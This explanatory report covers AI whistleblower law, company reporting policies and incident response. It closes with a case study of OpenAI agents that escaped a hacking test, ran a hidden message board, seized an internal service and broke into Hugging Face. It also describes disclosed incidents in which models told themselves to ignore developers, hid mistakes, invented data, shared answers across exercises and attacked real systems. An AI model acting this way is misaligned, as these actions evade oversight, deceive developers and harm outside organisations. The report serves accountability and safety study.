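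Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

A good channel for raising concerns does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

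### Whistleblower protection in California

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from using a policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, and from retaliating if she does. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, she must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

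SB 53, California's AI safety law, protects employees who warn about catastrophic risk only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A researcher who tests models for cyberattack abilities clearly qualifies, but an office manager who overhears that the tests went badly probably doesn't. Late amendments removed many job roles that earlier drafts had covered, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

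The Institute for Law & AI still considers the law a significant advance, because employees can now report a developer to the authorities for hiding a critical safety incident or making false statements about its safety framework. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

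Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director the report accuses (Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*). An employee who sues successfully can recover lawyers' fees. Illinois's new law has similar protections and requires the same monthly updates.

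These rules suit a researcher who thinks a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but they do little for one worried about scattered dosing errors, which fall below the law's threshold for catastrophe. The attorney general's office also has to understand the reports it receives. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, the office has said it is hiring an AI expert, and without one, American insiders might prefer to take their concerns to Europe.

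### The European route

Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. Unlike California's SB 53, it also protects people who go to the press if official channels have failed or the public faces imminent danger.

The European Commission's AI Office has a secure online tool for reports about companies that provide AI models. Whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions without giving up their anonymity (Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). The office must normally explain within three months what it has done, or within six months in exceptional cases (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People who reported breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on confidentiality until 2 August 2026,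 when the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation began to apply to them.

The AI Office's reporting tool lets employees, contractors and suppliers report breaches of the AI Act and dangers to health or fundamental rights. But protection against retaliation covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law, according to AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers. A researcher in San Francisco could therefore lose her job for sending a report. The office also has a separate channel for firms that build on general-purpose models (CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*), which could suit a supplier whose hospital tool depends on one.

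### Policies and track records

The Future of Life Institute's survey of the nine companies in its 2026 index included 16 questions about whistleblowing. They covered who oversees reports, whether investigators need management's permission, which concerns and people the policy covers, whether staff can go outside the company, and whether any contract could deter them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave new answers. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped these questions, saying nothing had changed since the previous year, and the other four companies didn't return the survey.

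The institute also scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn from international standards, the EU directive and concerns specific to AI. A company got 0 for any item it had disclosed nothing about.

| Company | Publishes its whistleblower policy? | Average quality score | Track record in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | No reported retaliation; renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024 |
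| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct is public | 5.6 | Several claims of retaliation at Google, one of which a tribunal dismissed |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | Disputes over exit agreements; fired an executive who had opposed a product |
| Meta | No, but it publishes a summary | 4.7 | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | Staff leaked documents about a project to record their faces |
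| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | Alibaba fired a woman who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | Nothing reported |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No | 0.0 | Nothing reported |

Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI without publishing a policy, because the institute also gave credit for what companies told it in its survey. The institute publishes the survey answers, but outsiders can't check Google DeepMind's answers against its policy. The leading companies scored well for offering several ways to report concerns and for accepting reports about breaches of their own safety frameworks. They did much worse on what happens after a report, and none got any points for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation or for measuring whether the system works.

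Anthropic scored 10 for anonymous two-way messaging but 0 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. OpenAI and Google each scored 0 for the messaging and 10 for the separate channel. Anthropic also scored 0 on whether it promises feedback within three months, although California law already requires monthly updates for covered staff. OpenAI's policy did not list former employees among the people it protects, and it doesn't explicitly cover misleading claims to regulators or the public about AI abilities.

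The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. But some of the cases in those records are weak evidence. For example, a London tribunal judge dismissed all the claims of a Google sales employee who said managers had retaliated against her for reporting a colleague. Other cases have little to do with AI safety, though they may still influence an engineer deciding whether to report a dangerous model.

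### Meta's non-disparagement agreement

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, and it can cover true criticism. Meta says Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed one when she left. After she published a memoir, *Careless People*, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, and her lawyer says he can't promote the book either.

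The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Meta's policy scores reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement" of the agreement. They recommended stronger whistleblower protection and a culture that matches the policy.

Meta says that Wynn-Williams broke a contract, and has called the book false and defamatory. It told the institute that all its personnel can read its full whistleblower policy. The company is also developing a process for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework, with an option to remain anonymous. Reports will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

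Companies routinely enforce contracts, and Meta is entitled to dispute a book it considers false. But Meta scored 0 on whether it states that such agreements can't block safety warnings. It could add that exception and still pursue its case against Wynn-Williams. The new process also has a weakness, because an employee worried about a decision by the Chief AI Officer would send her report to him.

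### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2026 firings

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In May that year Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling very capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

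The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

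OpenAI has changed its formal policies a good deal since then. It publishes its policy on raising concerns, runs an anonymous reporting line and lets any employee flag an incident for disclosure. It told the Future of Life Institute that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses except in individual mutual agreements. Its confidentiality clauses can still limit what staff tell the public, but not what they tell regulators. Under SB 53, staff can now legally report some of the risks in the 2024 letter.

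Two disputes in 2026 tested these changes. In January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating against him. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

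Around 1 October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)) and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. They allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

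OpenAI may have had a good reason for the firings. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. Such details could help an attacker. The company had also just found the recorder in its conference room. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect them, and withheld judgment on whether the firings were right.

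But OpenAI had itself invited Redwood Research in for six days after the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR's investigation. People in such jobs talk to outsiders constantly and need to know exactly what they may say. In their letter, the three argue that if people can be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone else has to guess what is allowed. Even if OpenAI was right about the breach, it could have reduced this fear by publishing the rule it applied. Twenty House Democrats asked the company to explain what the researchers had shared and why that justified firing them, and to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

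### What departures and leaks can show

People who resign publicly or talk to reporters are a self-selected group. Suppose 5% of the staff at a company with 2,000 employees are afraid to raise concerns. Just three of those 100 people could keep the company in the news for a week. At a second company of the same size, 60% are too afraid to raise concerns, and nobody talks to reporters. Someone relying on the news would wrongly conclude that fear was more common at the first company. The index's blank entries for DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai are similarly hard to interpret, and its reviewers disagreed about whether to count them in the companies' favour.

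Former staff can also have motives beyond safety. Some join a competitor, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic, and others have a grievance about how they left. Current staff often own shares that would lose value in a scandal. Kokotajlo was willing to give up $2 million, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but he may still have misjudged the risk.

Testimony is most useful when it contains something outsiders can check. Reporters could read OpenAI's exit agreements, and the company then changed them, so outsiders no longer have to take anyone's word for the complaint about them. Leike's remark about shiny products is an informed judgment from someone who saw the decisions, but outsiders can't test it in the same way. Similar accounts from people in different teams, over several years, deserve more weight than several resignations in one week, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic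 that *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February.

Open dissent can also be a good sign. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Hundreds of staff were therefore willing to speak up, although we can infer little from the number about those who didn't sign. Knowing how many would sign now, after the firings, would be more informative.

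An anonymous survey would reach the quiet majority of staff. The Future of Life Institute's standard for good practice is that at least 70% of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", but its index lists no published result from any of the nine companies. Someone independent would need to run the survey, because employees who don't trust the company's reporting line have little reason to trust a survey the company runs.

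## What do developers do when something goes wrong?

Once someone has reported a problem, a company needs a practised way to respond. Security engineers call this incident response and usually divide it into preparation, detection, triage, containment, investigation, notification, recovery and learning. They developed these stages for problems like crashed servers and stolen passwords. The stages also suit AI fairly well, but the work within them changes because a model can do harm without a software bug or an intruder.

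### A bad morning at the hospital

Suppose an update to one hospital's scanner makes small brain bleeds look fainter, and the company's software starts ranking those scans too low. The total number of urgent scans barely changes, so the alarm on the daily count doesn't go off.

Much of the response depends on preparation done months earlier. The company needs a phone number that someone at the hospital will answer at night, a switch that returns the list of scans to order of arrival, and staff who have practised using both. It should also have kept a record of which version of the model ranked each scan, and a copy of the previous version. A firm that rents a frontier developer's model may not have that copy, and the developer can withdraw old versions.

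Failures are harder to detect than in ordinary software, where a crashed server is obvious, because a wrong ranking looks just like a right one. A radiologist might find that the software has put two of the morning's ten bleeds near the bottom of the list. If it normally misranks one bleed in a hundred, two errors in ten would happen by chance on fewer than one morning in 200, so the company should act when she calls rather than wait for a third error.

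Triage means deciding how serious a problem is and who should handle it. A model can behave harmfully even when engineers find no bug in the code and the security team finds no intruder. Both teams can then close their tickets without anyone addressing the behaviour, so the company needs a category for harmful model behaviour and a person responsible for it.

To contain the problem, the company switches off the ranking at this hospital and any other with the same scanner. A frontier developer has a harder choice, because shutting down a model could cut off thousands of customers, including hospitals that need it that day. The developer could instead block one kind of request, remove the model's access to certain tools or return to an older version. None of these measures works for a model whose weights are public.

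The investigators run the scans through the software again, changing one thing at a time, and find that the ranking recovers when they restore the old brightness. Chatbots are harder to investigate because the same question can get a different answer each time, and a model's explanation of what it did may be wrong.

Developers shouldn't wait until the investigation is over to notify customers. The hospital needs to hear about the fault the same morning, so that doctors can reread the scans taken since the update. If the fault is in a rented model, the frontier developer has to warn the software firm, which then has to warn the hospital.

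During recovery, a programmer can usually fix ordinary code and send out a patch, but nobody can simply edit the part of a model that handles faint bleeds. The company can retrain the model on the new images, but this may make it worse at spotting something else, so the engineers have to repeat all the tests. In the meantime, they can correct the brightness of the scans before the model processes them.

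### Why near misses matter

In this example nobody was hurt, because the one-hour rule ensured that a doctor saw every scan in time. By closing the case for that reason, the company would lose a chance to learn from the error before anyone is hurt. If one misranked bleed in fifty causes lasting injury, a company that counts only injuries will ignore, on average, 49 warnings before the first injury.

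Staff who review a near miss should ask what prevented the harm. If it was the one-hour rule, they have some evidence that the rule works. If a radiologist happened to scroll down, the company was lucky and should respond as though a patient had been hurt.

Reporting a problem can be useful before anyone knows whether harm occurred. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* described posts by Meta employees about Muse, the company's AI agent. Muse had done things nobody asked it to do, and staff worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. Meta could check its logs for either problem without waiting for a customer to report seeing someone else's messages.

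Companies can also learn from each other's near misses. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't see how much they share, and small companies that supply AI to hospitals aren't members.

### Response plans on paper

OpenAI's governance framework summarises its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident through automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators, the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff then decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams contain it and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. Afterwards the company works on longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective "if needed". It also checks whether it must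 report the incident to the authorities, or whether other "external outreach is advisable".

Including the press and off-platform activity is realistic, because outsiders sometimes notice a model's behaviour first. But the summary doesn't identify who takes charge, and it contains no severity scale, time limits or specific promise to warn affected customers. A public document can reasonably leave out details that would help an attacker, but a severity scale would reveal very little.

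OpenAI keeps a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. A model that breaks into another company's computers could fall under both plans, and the framework doesn't specify which team would lead. Unless the company has settled this internally, staff will have to work it out during an emergency.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised procedures for pausing training and for responding to stolen weights and severe jailbreaks, including cutting off access if nothing else worked. It also promised to rehearse these procedures. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework dealt mainly with models approaching a danger threshold. The company said it would aim to inform governments if such a model posed an unmitigated risk to public safety, but the framework offered little guidance on accidents.

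California requires companies that run driverless cars to give police and firefighters a plan explaining how to reach a remote operator, how to tell whether a car is driving itself, how to turn that mode off and how to move the car off the road. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, publishes its plan. The plan covers only part of incident response, but firefighters can use it without knowing anything about Waymo's management.

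### What developers must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice both set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities.

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What counts | Death or injury after theft of weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | A death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach |
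| Most urgent deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Other deadlines | 15 days | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Follow-up | No fixed schedule | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

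From 2027, New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU code's shorter deadlines and follow-up reports suit a fast-moving accident better than California's ordinary 15-day deadline, though a first report filed after two days will contain guesses.

California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU code's starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. So a company that takes three months to notice a problem can still report it on time. This is hard to avoid, because developers can't report incidents they don't know about, but it means the deadlines don't encourage better monitoring.

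Most near misses fall outside both sets of rules. California's category for deception is a partial exception, because it doesn't require an injury. Medical regulators go much further. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a serious incident includes one that "might have led" to a death. The scan company might therefore have to report its near miss, but the code wouldn't require a frontier developer to report a comparable mistake by its model in a hospital's note-writing tool.

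Some strange behaviour fits no clear category. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the posts weren't clearly a security breach or a serious harm under the EU code. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks.

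### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

OpenAI published a procedure for such cases on 16 September, eleven days after that acknowledgement, and with it disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the incidents in the Axios article *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

In one case, an unreleased model related to Astra wrote summaries of its own work that included instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. Another model searched for other people's leaked access keys and made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the information it was looking for. In two cases, models uploaded files to public websites without permission. In the remaining case, models used an internal software store to swap answers between training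 exercises that were supposed to be separate.

The summaries probably come closest to California's category for deception. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Axios that the company was making the disclosures voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed.

Under the new procedure, the safety and alignment teams review each case that an employee flags and place it on one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
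- **Minor investigation:** it aims to publish within twelve business days.
- **Larger investigation:** publication takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may issue a short notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. The procedure favours disclosure even when staff aren't sure an incident matters. This is a sensible default because somebody at another company may recognise a pattern that OpenAI's staff miss.

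The slowest track covers many of the cases where outsiders have the most at stake. Some delay is justified because an organisation may need to fix a vulnerability before the public reads about it. But OpenAI could commit to warning that organisation privately on the first day, which would help a hospital, for example, more than a public notice twelve business days later.

OpenAI employees who believe the company should disclose an incident can take the case to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. This helps if a cautious middle manager blocked the disclosure, but much less if the leaders already know about the incident and have kept quiet, as Reuters reported in the wiki case. The board's safety committee would be a better last resort.

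### How Anthropic and Meta disclosed their test incidents

Public disclosure can make other companies check their own systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later and found that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a detailed timeline of Anthropic's response. The models being tested were supposed to attack fictional targets in a network run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic started its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and identified the three incidents on Friday. On Monday it notified Irregular and the affected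 organisations, except one it hadn't yet managed to reach. It told the public on 30 July.

That is quicker than most corporate disclosures, but a weekend's delay could have mattered if one of the three had been a hospital. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months, and the two organisations it reached hadn't noticed either.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model reached outside systems without authorisation. It reported some embarrassing details. In the four runs involving one organisation, the model recognised that the target was real and carried on. In another case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic thought it should have stopped sooner.

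The company described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for the causes of an accident instead of someone to punish. It said it would make fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though Irregular had run the test network. It admitted that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the tests as they ran.

Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. In a letter of 10 August, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) and 21 colleagues questioned this, noting that the evidence seemed to come from the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic's own research had found often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. A bad network setting also does not easily explain the four runs in which a model knew its target was real.

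Another case makes the operational explanation look incomplete. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that one of its models had also taken unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model was meant to have internet access.

Anthropic replied to Congress on 24 August, but Casar called the answers insufficient. The company had not released its logs or fully explained when staff must tell leaders, affected parties and the government about an incident. He also saw no sign that Anthropic would have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had offered to publish one lightly redacted transcript, and said it was holding back others to protect the affected organisations. Protecting them is a fair reason to remove names, but it doesn't explain why Congress couldn't have the rules for reporting incidents.

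By the end of August, Anthropic was ready to resume testing. It planned better containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers and changes to its models, and it moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. METR was to carry out an independent review.

Meta disclosed its own incident on 5 August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service, much as other companies' models had. Irregular told Reuters that the problem was the "exact same" one Anthropic had disclosed the week before and that it involved no sophisticated attack (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

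Meta didn't name the model, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) thanked Meta for sharing its preliminary findings but asked for a time-stamped account of when it detected the breach and warned the victim. She also asked for the name of whoever could approve tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic had volunteered most of the equivalent dates. Meta later published a retrospective. Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, criticised it for devoting fifteen words to the website Meta's model had breached.

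Anthropic's account was much more useful to other developers because they could see which assumption had failed and look for the same mistake in their own tests. In its initial statement, Meta attributed the error to Irregular, which seems accurate, but said less about what Meta itself should have checked.

### Cathedral's unwelcome findings

Companies also learn about failures from people they may not like or trust. In October 2026, the cybersecurity startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through flaws in software from other suppliers. Cathedral said the agents needed less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

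Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said the startup had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. Anthropic meant this as reassurance, and it does suggest that the company's own software was fairly well defended, but a real attacker could also get in through the supplier.

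The companies also disagreed about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused Cathedral, which had been working under its bug bounty programme, of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). As of June, Anthropic's rules asked researchers for detailed reports with steps the company could reproduce, because a company can't be sure it has closed every way in unless it knows everywhere the researchers went.

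Cathedral, a cybersecurity company only months old, stood to gain from a dramatic story, and one of its founders had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic filed to go public that same day, so it had an obvious interest in playing the story down. These motives don't affect whether the flaws existed, and Anthropic confirmed the central finding.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The spokesperson added that Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the monitoring caught only part of what Cathedral did, it could have missed a quieter intruder.

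## What did OpenAI's Hugging Face incident show about missed warnings?

In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the isolation around a test of their hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed or investigated signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives most of the dates.

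### Late May: forbidden internet access

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Many of the training tasks were supposed to give them no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. Some agents started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied their software, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access.

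In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether the team told anyone or had the power to stop a training run. The governance framework that OpenAI published that week provides for "employee escalation", so staff did have somewhere to take a concern. The same document describes models running in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning they normally can't send data out. A cautious rule would have required staff to pause the run if a model got internet access that nobody gave it, and to tell both the security team and the researchers who study how models behave.

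A pause in May might have helped more than a later one because the models were still being trained. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more common during a training run that contributed to the model that later led the attack. Training also reinforced the behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to try similar things in July.

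### 27 June: the test carries on

By late June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network scanning. The on-call responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the internal service as a message board and as a route into the network. They advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

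These responders seem to have known more than anyone else at the company at that point, although they apparently missed that agents had taken administrator control of the service a day earlier. Their advice evidently settled the matter. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning, but they may have seen the alarm as proof that the test was working, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking.

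But each agent had an assigned target, and OpenAI's internal service wasn't one of them. Under a cautious rule, staff could expect attacks on the assigned target, but an attack on anything else would stop the test until someone had explained it.

The agents carried on for another week, until their activity crashed the service late on 4 July.

### 5 to 7 July: a quick repair

On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes that amounted to a takeover of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the service, removed a credential that many research jobs had shared, and reported to the software's maker the flaw the agents had used. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

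As a repair of a broken service, the response was fast and competent. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realise that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. The rebuild then wiped the board as a side effect.

These leaders had enough authority, since their responders had just shut down a service that researchers depended on, but they lacked information. OpenAI's account doesn't say who approved the restart. A cautious rule would have required whoever approved the restart to read an explanation of what the models had been trying to do and see evidence that the rebuilt environment could contain them. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), and had a new message board that afternoon.

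### 11 to 21 July: Hugging Face finds out first

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories without OpenAI's knowledge. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security staff had dealt with models taking over an internal service less than two weeks earlier. Under a cautious rule, they would have searched their network records whenever an AI company that their models might contact reported a break-in. There was evidence to find, since Hugging Face said when the two companies compared findings on 20 July that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's internal service.

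OpenAI discovered its role only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July a security tool flagged odd activity in the company's research systems, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public the next day.

### Had the warnings become routine?

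The normalisation of deviance, Vaughan's term for what happened at NASA before the Challenger accident, fits the decision of 27 June fairly well. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem that it is constantly patching. When models cheat often, a new case can look like just another bug. The responders saw that models had gone outside their limits, but nothing terrible had followed, and they let the test continue.

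Normalisation of deviance fits the rest of the incident less well. NASA's tolerance grew over many shuttle flights, but the whole sequence at OpenAI took less than seven weeks, and different people saw different pieces of it. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the leaders on 5 July knew about the message board and dismissed it. These events are closer to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which an organisation's own divisions keep people from seeing what their colleagues know.

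Divisions between teams don't excuse everyone, though. If members of Congress are right that two employees warned executives about weak monitoring months earlier, the executives had heard about the general weakness, even if not about the message board.

METR has argued that AI companies should systematically log incidents of this kind and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even a simple log would have helped, because someone reading the entries for late May, 27 June and 5 July together would have seen models repeatedly using the same service to get out.

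### How much of this is hindsight?

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If the on-call team had received 300 alerts a month from hacking tests, nearly all of them harmless, a rule that stopped the test after every alert would have caused about ten stops a day. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts were harmless, so outsiders can't judge how unusual the one on 27 June looked at the time.

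The attack also surprised one of the outside investigators, whose personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes it as "a major warning shot".

It is fairer to judge the staff by what they had already established than by what happened at Hugging Face. In late May, a team had seen internet access that OpenAI's own rules disallowed. By 27 June, the responders had finished investigating the alert and knew it was real. By 5 July, they had found that models had taken over a service. Staff could have decided that models exceeding their limits were a reason to stop without predicting an attack on another company. It would be wrong to expect the same on 17 July, when linking a stranger's break-in to an internal test took some imagination.

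OpenAI described the missed warnings differently in two accounts published the same day. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, it wrote that they "should have", conceding that its response fell short and not only that it had missed an opportunity. The evidence from June and July supports the stronger wording.

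Stopping earlier might not have prevented the break-in. Staff might have paused the test on 27 June, fixed one flaw and restarted it, much as they did on 7 July. The model would still have had whatever tendencies it learned in training.

### What METR and Redwood found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that were still active and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they also tended to help their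 "peers".

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to generate an answer to any of their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't switched on that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many of them had started with tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI's investigation also found that earlier, on 8 May, an agent had tried to break into the internal service after being given a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible. Someone reviewing the test's design might have asked what a very persistent model would do with a problem that had no solution.

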